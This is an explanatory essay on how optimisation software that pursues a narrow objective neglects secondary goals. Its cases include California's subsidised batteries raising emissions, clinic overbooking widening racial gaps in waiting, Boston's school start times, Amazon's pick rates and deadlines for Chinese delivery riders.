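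The bill follows the same formula, with prices in place of emissions rates. If power costs 20 cents per kWh in the first hour and 35 in the second (invented prices), charging costs 23.5 cents and discharging saves 35, so the owner gains 11.5 cents. A carbon charge would have to exceed about 2,270 dollars per tonne to cancel that gain.

Charging at a different time would cost much less. Suppose power in another hour costs 21 cents and has an emissions rate of 0.20. Charging then would reduce the owner's gain by 1.2 cents, but emissions would fall by 0.18 kilograms instead of rising by 0.05, at a cost of about 50 dollars per tonne avoided. Software that optimises only the bill will still choose the hour that is one cent cheaper.

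Timing can make up for poor efficiency. At 44 percent efficiency, the battery in the first example would add 0.49 kilograms of emissions. But it would reduce emissions if it charged when the grid had surplus solar power, because the marginal emissions rate would then be zero.

### Two years of measured increases

Itron's *2016 SGIP Advanced Energy Storage Impact Evaluation* (2017) covers 716 subsidised battery projects. About half were in homes, but these had only 4 percent of the capacity and their data were too poor to use. The results therefore come from a sample of 259 other sites, such as shops, schools and hotels. Itron estimated the marginal emissions rate for every 15 minutes of the year, then compared each customer's emissions with what they would have been without the battery.

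The non-residential batteries raised emissions by 726 tonnes, or roughly 8 kilograms per kWh of battery capacity. Average efficiency was 44 percent for the smaller projects and 74 percent for the larger ones. Many of the small batteries performed badly because their cooling and electronics kept drawing power while they sat idle. The larger projects also raised emissions, even though they met the programme's efficiency standard on average.

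E3 (2018), a consultancy that worked on both evaluations, reports that 828 installations again caused a net increase in emissions in 2017. The CPUC's *Decision Approving Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Requirements* (2019) puts the increase at 1,436 tonnes for commercial projects and about 116 tonnes for homes.

The figure for homes comes from meters on only 30 batteries. Most of them held their charge as backup for power cuts. When they ran, they tended to discharge while the sun was shining and charge in the early evening, when demand on the grid was highest. None of the homes had a tariff that varied by time of day, so the owners had no financial reason to use them differently.

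### Tariffs that rewarded the wrong hours

Businesses did have tariffs that varied by time of day, but the expensive hours often began around noon, when California has plenty of solar power, while the strain on the grid came later in the day. Most businesses also paid a demand charge, a monthly fee based on their highest power use. A battery can lower this fee by discharging whenever the business's own use spikes, whatever is happening on the grid. The smaller batteries did this, charging and discharging throughout the day. In the hour of highest demand on the grid in 2016, they drew more power than they supplied.

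Itron also simulated how the batteries would have run if their software had known the future and pursued a single goal. It modelled 223 projects and scaled the results up to the whole programme:

| Goal of the software | Change in customers' bills (million dollars) | Change in grid costs (million dollars) | Change in CO2 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bills | −4.9 | +0.02 | +1,419 |
| Lowest grid costs | +20.8 | −5.1 | −448 |
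| Lowest emissions | +28.4 | +0.05 | −18,804 |

Software that minimised bills perfectly would have nearly doubled the emissions increase that Itron measured. Minimising emissions instead of bills would have cut emissions by 20,223 tonnes and cost customers $33.3 million, or about $1,650 per tonne. But it would have raised grid costs by only about $30,000, or $1.50 per tonne. Almost all of the customers' loss came from how the tariffs charged them, not from the cost of supplying the power.

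### The 2019 rules

In 2018 the state legislature told the CPUC to ensure that subsidised batteries reduced emissions. The resulting rules applied to projects that submitted complete applications from April 2020 onward.

A new commercial project receives half its subsidy at the start and the rest over five years. Each year it must reduce emissions by at least 5 kilograms per kWh of capacity, and it loses one dollar for every kilogram it falls short. This is a soft constraint with a penalty of 1,000 dollars per tonne. A solar and storage trade association objected that the penalty was many times any carbon price used elsewhere. The CPUC replied that a lower penalty would not motivate companies enough.

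The rule is milder than it looks from the price. A project that reduces emissions by 4 kilograms loses about 3 percent of that year's payment, and a project that raises emissions still receives part of the payment until the increase reaches 30 kilograms. Staff had proposed requiring a reduction of 25 kilograms for full payment. The CPUC settled on 5 kilograms, partly because half of all projects could reach that in modelling with little or no loss of bill savings.

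The software needs data on when the grid is clean to follow the rule, so the CPUC ordered a public signal that estimates the marginal emissions rate every five minutes, along with forecasts up to a day ahead. The estimate is based on how efficient a gas plant would have to be to break even at the current wholesale price of power. A high price implies an inefficient plant with high emissions. If the price is too low for any gas plant to break even, the rate is set to zero, on the assumption that renewable power is meeting the extra demand.

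The signal is thus a proxy too. The CPUC uses it both to set payments and to evaluate the programme, so if the signal is wrong about which plant responds to extra demand, the same error will affect how the batteries operate and how the programme is evaluated.

New household applicants had to join an approved tariff with time-varying prices if one was available, but homes did not have to follow the signal. By then the utilities had begun to offer tariffs whose expensive hours started at 4 pm or later.

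### Emissions in 2024

Verdant Associates' *2024 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (2026) finds that the programme's batteries reduced emissions by 28,433 tonnes in 2024. It uses data from 5 percent of the programme's home batteries (2,006) and 77 percent of its batteries at other sites (1,318).

| Batteries | Change in emissions (kg per kWh of capacity) |
|---|---|
| All homes | −19 |
| Homes charging from their own solar panels | −22 |
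| Homes with solar panels, charging overnight | +5 |
| Homes without solar panels | +7 |
| All other sites | −10 |
| Other sites with solar panels | −17 |
| Other sites without solar panels | −6 |

About 6 percent of the home batteries paired with solar panels charged overnight, twice the share in 2023. Verdant suggests their owners may be using cheap night rates meant for electric cars. These batteries saved 33 dollars a year per kWh of capacity, while batteries that charged from solar panels and also discharged in the expensive hours saved 21 dollars. The overnight group saved more partly because it used its batteries more. Even so, some tariffs evidently still reward charging at times that raise emissions.

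The share of home batteries that were under-used, with fewer than 52 charging cycles in the year, rose from 6 to 13 percent. These under-used batteries also increased emissions, but minimising the bill can't be the reason, because they slightly raised their owners' bills. Many of these owners keep the battery full in case of a power cut. That protection can be very valuable to a household, but the figures for bills and emissions don't include it.

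### Signal, solar panels or tariffs

No evaluation has measured how much each change contributed. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reports that Brian McAuley of Verdant credited several factors, including the new tariffs, minimum-use rules, programmes that pay customers to cut demand at peak times, and the public signal.

Home batteries first reduced emissions in 2019, by 4 kilograms per kWh of capacity. This was before the rules took effect or the final signal was due, so the signal can't have started the improvement in homes.

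The spread of solar panels can't explain it either, because about 97 percent of the programme's home batteries already had them in 2018, the same share as in 2024. The effect on emissions depends on when the batteries charge. Evaluators don't credit a battery with the clean power from the panels, because the panels would have generated it anyway. A battery that charges at noon lowers emissions by storing power when the grid needs it least and releasing it in the evening, when gas plants would otherwise generate more.

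Many batteries have a setting that stores surplus solar power for the home's own use, and this was the most common way of running them in 2024. That setting could have encouraged daytime charging, as could a federal tax credit that used to require batteries to charge mostly from on-site renewable power. Congress has since removed that requirement, which may have contributed to the growth in overnight charging.

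Before the CPUC wrote the 2019 rules, a working group ran more than 5,000 simulations. On the new tariffs, home batteries without solar panels reduced emissions in 67 percent of runs, and in 100 percent when the software also followed the signal. Batteries with solar panels did so in 83 percent of runs without the signal and 84 percent with it. This suggests that the signal adds a good deal for a battery without solar panels but little for one that already charges from them.

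The CPUC's staff had justified doubts about these results, which combined six models with different assumptions. One scenario had only six runs, while several had more than 400. The shares also don't show how much emissions fell. In a separate simulation of 15 homes, the 2017 evaluation found that batteries minimising the bill still raised emissions on a new tariff, though by less than on the old one.

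The strongest evidence for the signal comes from businesses, where money depends on following it. Batteries without solar panels reduced emissions by 6 kilograms at non-residential sites but added 7 kilograms in homes. But businesses also have different tariffs and use power at different times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the signal's effect. For homes, daytime charging and later peak prices probably account for most of the improvement. More solar power on the grid has also made it easier for batteries to charge when electricity is clean.

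### How much better the batteries could do

Verdant Associates also simulated ideal operation in 2024 for some of the batteries. In this group, the home batteries reduced emissions by about 30 kilograms per kWh of capacity, but could have reduced them by 92 if the software had minimised emissions. Batteries at other sites reduced emissions by 2 kilograms per kWh and could have reduced them by well over 100. Minimising the utilities' costs would have cut emissions nearly as much as minimising emissions.

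These figures overstate what real software could do, because the simulation assumed that future demand and solar output were known. The group was also unrepresentative. Across the whole programme, the actual reductions were 19 kilograms for homes and 10 for other sites. Verdant therefore presents the results as indicating only the direction of the effect.

The effect of minimising bills on emissions has reversed since 2016. It increased emissions in Itron's simulation but would now reduce them by 31 to 35 kilograms. Some of that change comes from Verdant's model, which allowed batteries at sites with solar panels to charge only from those panels. This ruled out the overnight charging that saves some owners more money.

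Cleaner operation also costs owners less than it once did. In Verdant's simulation of home batteries for 2022, reported by Utility Dive, minimising the bill saved customers 21 dollars and cut emissions by 29 kilograms per kWh of capacity. Minimising emissions instead saved them 13 dollars and cut emissions by 56 kilograms. The extra reduction cost owners about 300 dollars per tonne, compared with 1,650 in the 2016 simulation. The earlier figure mostly reflects businesses with demand charges, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

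### A theorem about missing goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse mathematically what happens when an optimiser's formula leaves out something that people care about. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and define each so that more is better. For a battery, these could be money saved and emissions avoided. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

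- People's overall satisfaction, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises with every attribute, so more of one thing leaves less room for the others.
- Each attribute has a minimum, bᵢ, below which it can't fall.
- The optimiser's formula rises with the attributes it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.

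If the optimiser keeps improving its score until it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute k were still above bₖ. The optimiser could lower it slightly, which would reduce C and free resources to raise an attribute that is in the formula. This would increase its score, so the state could not be final.

People don't necessarily end up worse off, because the gains on the included attributes might outweigh the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify the conditions under which continued optimisation makes overall satisfaction arbitrarily low. Roughly, the omitted attribute must be able to fall so far that no achievable gain elsewhere can make up for it.

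The Californian batteries in 2016 partly fit this pattern. The formula left out emissions, and the simulation suggests that better optimisation of the bill would have increased them further. But emissions stayed far below the worst possible level. A battery could have caused far more by charging in the dirtiest hours and discharging in the cleanest, but this would often have saved its owner nothing. In the theorem, giving up some of an omitted goal always frees resources for the goals in the formula, whereas extra emissions often do nothing to lower a bill. A battery's limited capacity also limits the emissions it can cause.

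The 2024 simulation fits the theorem even less well, since minimising bills reduced emissions compared with having no battery. The hours that were good for the bill were now often good for the climate too. But with emissions left out of the formula, the simulated home batteries achieved less than half of the reduction they could have.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it can help to make the formula take account of the whole state, including attributes it would otherwise ignore, and to let people revise it as the optimiser works. The CPUC's 5-kilogram rule resembles the first change, because it makes emissions count in a business's finances. The CPUC's regular evaluations allow the second, but they are slow. By the time Verdant's report on 2024 came out in July 2026, a home battery that began charging overnight in January 2024 had been doing so for two and a half years.

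## How scheduling and dispatch systems distribute waiting, hours and injury risk

Software that minimises a clinic's total waiting time gives the same score to a day on which ten patients each wait six minutes and a day on which one patient waits an hour, because both add up to 60 minutes. If the second schedule saves the clinic a cent elsewhere, the software will choose it, and nothing in the formula stops the same patient from waiting again the next day.

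Adding a term for people's comfort doesn't solve this, because that term is usually a total or an average too. In *The Optimization Trilemma*, Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026) study systems that coordinate many participants, such as households that run their appliances when the grid has spare power. Their formula has separate weights for the system's inefficiency, the participants' average discomfort and how unevenly that discomfort is spread. In a network of thousands, a household that must do its washing at three every morning barely moves the average. It may leave the scheme, which would make the system less efficient.

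### Measures of fairness and their price

Suppose a dispatch program can divide a week's orders among three couriers in three ways. The earnings are invented.

| Plan | Courier 1 (euros) | Courier 2 (euros) | Courier 3 (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 600 | 500 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Y | 450 | 400 | 250 | 1,100 |
| Z | 330 | 330 | 330 | 990 |

A program that maximises total earnings picks X. One alternative is to judge each plan by its worst-off person:

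maximise min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ),

where uᵢ is what person i gets. This picks Z. For a burden such as waiting, the program would minimise the largest value instead.

Another measure is the gap between the averages of two groups:

gap = |average of group A − average of group B|.

If couriers 1 and 2 belong to one group and courier 3 to another, the gap is 450 euros under X, 175 under Y and zero under Z. A plan that paid everyone 100 euros would also have a gap of zero, so minimising the gap alone can make people poorer without helping anybody. The gap also depends on how the couriers are grouped. If courier 2 is in one group and couriers 1 and 3 are in the other, the gap under X is only 150 euros, although courier 3 still earns 100.

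A third measure, alpha-fairness, lets the designer choose how much extra weight people with little receive. The program maximises

u₁^(1−α)/(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)/(1−α),

or the sum of the logarithms of the uᵢ when α = 1. At α = 0 this is simply the total. As α rises, an extra euro counts for less the more a courier already earns, and for very large α the measure approaches the worst-off rule. The program picks X at α = 0, Y at any value from 0.5 to 3, and Z from 4 upwards. Somebody still has to choose α, and like a weight it can vary a good deal without changing the plan. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, treat the choice of the "right" objective as a problem in itself and concede that the notion can be "fairly nebulous".

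The same three researchers had earlier given the cost of fairness a standard definition. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define it as

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair plan) / highest possible total.

For the couriers, the price of fairness is 8.3 percent for Y and 17.5 percent for Z. The 2011 paper also gives upper limits for cases where each of n people could get the same maximum if the system favoured only them. The price is then at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness (α = 1) and at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for the worst-off rule. These limits are 8.6 and 11.1 percent for two people, and 81 and 96 percent for a hundred. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), the limit for the worst-off rule is exact for any number of people, and the limit for proportional fairness is exact when n is a square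 number.

These are worst cases, so a high limit doesn't mean that fairness would greatly reduce the total benefit in a particular clinic or depot. The only way to find out is to calculate the plan with and without the fairness requirement. Under the definition, a euro also counts the same whoever receives it, an assumption that people who ask for fairness usually reject.

The price can change over time, too. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, model a lender that minimises

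(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ is the weight on fairness. Borrowers who repay improve their credit scores, so lending to more people from a disadvantaged group can give the lender better applicants later. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a higher λ then leaves both the lender and the disadvantaged group better off than a lower one, although it looked more expensive on the original data. When they ran the model on real credit scores, small fairness weights lost out in this way if the lender counted only the results of loans it had made. The necessary weight grew as repayment raised scores more relative to the damage from default. This is a model of lending, not a field result, but it is a reason to be careful with any price of fairness that someone has calculated from last year's records.

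### Who waits in an overbooked clinic

When patients miss appointments, the doctor sits idle. Many clinics therefore overbook, giving two patients the same slot in the expectation that one won't come. In newer systems, a machine-learning model predicts each patient's chance of turning up. An optimiser then arranges the day to minimise what researchers call schedule cost, a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

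*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the result with five patients and four half-hour slots. The optimal schedule puts the two patients most likely to miss their appointments in the same slot, and the next most likely in the slot after it. Black patients in the United States miss appointments more often on average, partly because they are more likely to have low incomes, so all three of these patients are Black in the example. The two reliable patients, who are not Black, get the first and last slots.

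Suppose, for illustration, that the reliable patients turn up 90 percent of the time and the other three 60 percent. Both patients in the shared slot turn up on 36 percent of days, and one of them then waits half an hour and delays the next patient as well. Among patients who turn up, the first never waits, and the average wait is 9 minutes in the shared slot, about 11 in the slot after it and 6.5 in the last one. The reliable patients therefore wait about 3 minutes on average, and the others nearly 10. The formula does not include race. The optimiser double-books the patients with the worst attendance because two reliable patients sharing a slot would both turn up on 81 percent of days.

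Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, measured the effect with records from a large specialty clinic. A news report on Patsnap Synapse puts the data at about 40,000 appointments from the East Coast. With the standard method, Black patients waited about 30 percent longer than other patients. The researchers then tried four changes, two to the predictions and two to the optimiser's formula. Shanklin and colleagues give the results:

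| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | none | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Formula counts the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Formula counts the racial group expected to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

Removing data such as postcode, marital status and employment from the predictions left a third of the gap, because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlates with race. It also made the predictions worse, and so the schedules. The last method, which the researchers call race-aware, keeps the accurate predictions and changes only the waiting term. Instead of everyone's waiting time, the optimiser minimises

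waiting weight × max(waiting of Black patients, waiting of other patients) + idle-time and overtime terms.

Protecting the individuals expected to wait longest was less effective. Those individuals presumably include patients of every race, so helping them only partly closes the gap between racial groups. A clinic that wants to remove a racial disparity therefore can't assume that any sensible fairness term will work.

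An increase in cost of about 1 percent is far below the theoretical limits. An earlier abstract of the study, reprinted by The Living Library, describes the increase as not significant. It is probably this small because a clinic, like a power market, has many schedules with almost the same cost, and the standard formula does not favour the fairer ones.

In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), Harris calls the new method "a rare win-win-win situation", which is a slight overstatement. If the total cost doesn't fall and Black patients wait less, then other patients or the doctor must bear slightly more of it, though many people would think that fair.

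The researchers used real attendance records, but the waits came from computer-generated schedules, and the results don't include a trial of the new formula in a working clinic. Within the simulation, there is very good evidence that the formula can turn a difference in attendance into a difference in waiting, because the gap closed when the researchers changed one term and left the predictions alone. The study doesn't show how many clinics have such a gap. The division of responsibility is also fairly clear, since managers decide to overbook and choose which costs count, while the optimiser assigns patients to shared slots.

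The race-aware formula requires a clinic to use patients' race openly, which some managers will hesitate to do. Shanklin and colleagues note that US law regulated the use of such data in housing, lending and hiring, but not in healthcare, when they wrote. They also warn of a vicious circle in which people who have had bad experiences stop seeking care. If long waits make patients less likely to return, the standard method would create some of the absences it predicts, and the loss from using the race-aware formula would be even lower than 1 percent.

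### Boston's school start times

School buses cost less when each one can serve several schools in a morning, so districts stagger school start times. In 1990 Boston assigned its schools to start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 and adopted a policy of having them swap times every five years, which it never enforced. By 2017, 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, although early starts deprive teenagers of sleep. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, and *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.78 between household income and elementary start time.

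That year the district held a competition for better software, which these three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. They first produced a set of bus routes that needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff had planned by hand for the same start times. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year and saved nearly $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* gives the cut as 7 percent of the fleet.

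The start times themselves were harder. For each possible timetable, the program adds up two kinds of cost:

sum over schools of c(S, t) + sum over pairs of schools of c(S, t, S′, t′).

The program uses two kinds of cost. The first is how undesirable it is for a given school to start at a given time. The second depends on the start times of a pair of schools, mainly on whether one bus can serve both. Each goal has its own set of costs, and the program minimises their weighted average, with weights that represent the policymakers' priorities. One optional goal, limiting change, adds a cost whenever a school's start time differs from its present one.

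After asking the public about its values, the district set four goals, all to be achieved equitably: more high school students starting after 8 am, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4 pm, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and savings on buses to spend in classrooms. Goodman, in The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, reports that administrators told the school committee which goals had lost out, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

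The MIT team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked a timetable. The new timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 am from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 pm from 33 to 15 percent. Estimates of the yearly savings ran up to 15 or 18 million dollars. About 54 percent of students in each major racial group would have received the popular slot between 8 and 9 am. Under the old timetable, the highest share for any of these groups was 39 percent, among white students.

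The plan would also have changed the start times of 84 percent of schools, according to a second essay by Goodman, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. The school committee had approved the policy unanimously in December 2017. After families saw the times, more than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the plan and five city councillors asked for a delay. Parents of young children objected to the cost of after-school care and to having children on different timetables.

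The superintendent withdrew the plan on 22 December, though the more efficient bus routes stayed. In a letter quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), he wrote that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

Privileged families defending their advantage may explain only part of the opposition to Boston's new school start times. MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* notes that nearly all the protesters were white, while white families made up only about 15 percent of the school population. But the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan. According to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*, the branch believed the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour. A parent who works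 a fixed shift and can't afford childcare can't easily adapt to a new timetable, even a better one.

Both sides could appeal to fairness because they measured different things. The district compared the groups' start times, which the formula made nearly equal. Its critics compared how hard the change would be for each group, which was not one of the formula's objectives.

Officials, not the software, chose to rank stability below their other goals. The optimiser followed that ranking and moved 84 percent of the schools at once, which a planner working by hand could hardly have done, so it did affect how large the disruption was. But Goodman points out that the team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, particularly for families with children in several schools. The resulting timetable would have been less equal.

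The new timetable made its trade-off visible, so people could dispute it. The old timetable was also a trade-off, and a less equal one, but it lasted 27 years partly because nobody had to propose it. The district had consulted about 10,000 people in 17 meetings and elsewhere, mostly about values in the abstract. People who agree that teenagers need more sleep may still object when they learn that this means a first-grader starts school at 7:15. Still, one episode isn't enough to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of sudden and drastic change. Protests might have been just as strong if a committee had drawn up the same timetable by hand.

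Surveying people's preferences wouldn't have settled when Boston's schools should start. Families and staff mostly liked starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. The MIT team calculated that each extra point on the district's survey satisfaction score could require dozens of buses and tens of millions of dollars. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils also had lower response rates, so a formula based on the survey would have given families at those schools less influence.

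### A second attempt in San Francisco

Two of the Boston researchers, Delarue and Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on school start times in San Francisco. This time they gave officials a tool for exploring thousands of near-optimal timetables and seeing how each affected costs, preferences and existing routines. The district changed the times at all 133 of its schools in 2021. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports savings of more than $5 million a year. In a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved.

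*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which tests conversational planning software using San Francisco as an example, says that Boston's plan failed because people felt excluded. It adds that, rather than thinking in weights, parents ask that their child's school not start before 8:30, or that the plan not change too much for everyone else. A planner can turn the first request into a hard constraint and the second into the stability goal that Boston left out.

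The comparison between the cities is encouraging but weak evidence that the interactive tool explains San Francisco's success. The cities differ in their existing timetables and in the size of the changes, and the pandemic had already disrupted routines by 2021. The researchers who report the success also designed the tool. San Francisco does show that a district can change every school's hours and keep majority support.

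### Stable shifts at Gap

Retailers use software to match staff hours to expected customer numbers. A schedule that tracks demand closely saves on wages but gives employees hours that change from week to week. A company can test whether steadier hours would cost it money.

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that the clothing retailer Gap ran with researchers in 28 shops around San Francisco and Chicago for 35 weeks from late 2015. All the shops had already ended on-call shifts and begun to publish schedules two weeks ahead. The researchers randomly chose 19 shops for further changes and kept the other nine as a comparison. Managers in the 19 were to standardise the start and end times of shifts and give employees more consistent hours from week to week. Some part-time staff got a soft guarantee of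 at least 20 hours. Employees could swap shifts through an app, and some shops received extra staff at times when the researchers expected the additional staffing to increase sales.

Median sales in the 19 shops rose by 7 percent relative to the comparison group. A later analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), estimates that this kind of fairness raised sales by 3.3 percent and cut hours of labour by 1.8 percent, a productivity gain of 5.1 percent. More experienced staff stayed when their hours became steadier, and they may have sold more. A formula that minimises wages against a sales forecast would not include that benefit.

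This is the only randomised field experiment among the cases here, and it shows that the package of changes raised sales in those shops. It can't show which part of the package did so, and the extra staffing might account for some of the gain. The sample was also small, at 28 shops from one company. The experiment doesn't show that the scheduling software caused the instability. The researchers traced much of it to decisions by head office that a better optimiser would also have had to schedule around. Head office changed promotions at short notice, sent deliveries that didn't match the plan and announced visits by senior managers.

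### Pace and injury in Amazon's warehouses

Working faster can also raise the risk of injury, and a target for items per hour does not reflect that risk unless someone includes it. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, a report on Amazon's warehouses that draws on worker interviews and internal company documents.

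Amazon began an internal study, Project Soteria, in 2020. During the pandemic, the company had temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed its speed requirements and had let them take more time off. According to the committee, the Soteria team found that both policies reduced injuries and that faster work increased them. The team recommended making the policies permanent, but senior managers declined.

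Another study, Project Elderwand, examined workers who pick items from shelves that robots bring to them. The committee reports that the study linked the number of picks to back injuries and recommended a maximum of 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or one every 18 or 19 seconds. Amazon did not adopt the limit, and the committee says the company was concerned about the effect on customers. In an optimiser, the limit would be a hard constraint on each worker's burden. A target for a warehouse's average speed can't replace it, since the average may look safe while some people exceed the limit every day.

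Amazon said the report was factually wrong and accused the committee of using selective, outdated information. It said that a later internal review had found the Soteria analysis invalid, and that its rate of recordable injuries in the US had fallen by 28 percent since 2019. That rate could have fallen and still be high, and the committee responded that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023.

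Neither the industry comparison nor the Soteria study isolates the effect of pace. Warehouses differ in what they handle and how they record injuries, and the pandemic changed staffing and order volumes at the same time as the rules on discipline changed. If the committee describes Soteria correctly, it is stronger evidence than the industry comparison because it looked at what happened when a specific policy changed. Outsiders would need the data and Amazon's later review to judge whether Soteria or the review was right.

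Software can count picks and send the next shelf, but managers made the disputed decisions. The committee complains that they considered how a proposed limit would affect the business and rejected it. This differs from silent deprioritisation, where nobody notices that a goal has lost its influence.

### Delivery times in China

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation, *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, about couriers for the food delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me. The companies' software assigns orders, plans routes and predicts how long each delivery should take. That time becomes the rider's deadline, and a late delivery could mean a fine. According to *Renwu*, the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders described speeding, running red lights and riding against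 the traffic to deliver on time. In Shanghai, police figures for the first half of 2017 showed one delivery rider killed or injured every two and a half days on average.

Delivery deadlines can shrink without anyone deciding to shorten them. In a hypothetical case, the software allows 5 percent more than the recent average delivery time, and riders who fear a fine finish 10 percent early. A 40-minute deadline then leads to 36-minute deliveries and a new deadline of 37.8 minutes. After five rounds, the deadline is about 30 minutes. *Renwu* described the same kind of loop, in which riders broke traffic rules to be on time and their faster trips became data for the next prediction. The balance between speed and safety shifts even though the rule stays the same. The rule also treats delivery time as evidence of what is feasible, when part of it reflects how much risk riders are prepared to take.

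The companies responded within a day or so. Ele.me announced a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. Many readers objected that Ele.me was asking customers to fix a problem the company had created. In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms to set more moderate requirements for punctuality and the number of orders, and not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders.

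Two months later, Meituan explained how it set its delivery times. Its software calculated one estimate with a prediction model and three more as safeguards, based on factors such as distance and the separate stages of a delivery, then used the longest of the four. This weakens the loop, because faster riding shortens the deadline only if it lowers the longest estimate. It may not stop the loop, since the safeguards may also use past deliveries.

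Rules that took effect in March 2022 require companies that manage workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay and rest, and also impose disclosure duties. In November 2024 the authorities began another campaign against harmful algorithms, including those that set delivery times so short that riders break traffic rules. Meituan then committed to phasing out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025.

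Ending the fine makes a late delivery cheaper for the rider, but the deadline stays the same and a rider paid per order still earns more by riding faster. Managers chose the pay per order and the fines, while the prediction software could have shortened the deadlines without any further decision. *Renwu*'s interviews make it plausible that both contributed to accidents, but they can't show how much. The number of riders was also growing quickly, so casualties would probably have risen even with a fixed deadline. A platform could test the effect of deadlines by giving randomly chosen districts longer delivery times and comparing injuries per kilometre.

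## How learned controllers and language-model agents treat secondary goals

Every optimiser described so far works out a new plan each time it runs, from a formula that its operator could open and edit. A learned controller has no such formula once it is in use. Its designer trains it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a score called the reward after each one. Training adjusts a neural network until its actions earn as much reward in total as possible. For a heating system, the reward in each quarter of an hour might be

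reward = −(energy used) − w × (degrees outside the comfort range),

where w is the weight on comfort.

After training, the engineer installs only the network, which turns measurements and weather forecasts into a setting for the heat pump. The weight w shaped all of the network's tens of thousands of numbers but isn't stored as one of them, so an operator who wants a warmer building can't raise w without retraining the network.

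The main alternative, model predictive control (MPC), keeps the formula. At every step, the software uses a model of the building to find the plan for the next day or so that minimises energy plus w × discomfort, then carries out the plan's first step. If the operator changes w, the next plan uses the new value.

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. Training a network took only 10 to 13 minutes on a powerful chip, so retraining can be quick. But the researchers ran a separate 128-trial search for suitable training settings for each weight, and they had an accurate simulator of the house, which few building owners are likely to have.

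In this test, a weight of 1 meant using up to 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity to avoid one degree-hour of discomfort, which is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour. The researchers tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. At the lowest weights, leaving the heating off scored best. Most of the change in energy use occurred between weights of 0.05 and 0.4. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 increased the learned controllers' energy use by only 5 to 9 percent and cut discomfort to about a seventh of its earlier level.

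The effect of a given weight depended on the method. At a weight of 0.07, MPC left the heating off, while the learned controllers already used it. An operator who switched between MPC and a learned controller but kept the old weight could get a very different trade-off.

### A month in an occupied house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods in a house in Indiana whose occupants wanted 18 °C at night and 20 °C the rest of the day. Each method ran the heating for about a month.

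| | Thermostat alone | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature (°C) | 19.9 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| People predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Energy saved, allowing for the weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also allowing for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

The learned controller looks slightly better than MPC on energy alone, but more than half of its saving seems to have come from keeping the house cooler. Without that effect, it looks slightly worse than MPC. Neither difference is statistically significant. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller. In two of those cases, the house was at the 18 °C they had asked for at that time, so even the target temperature was an imperfect proxy for comfort.

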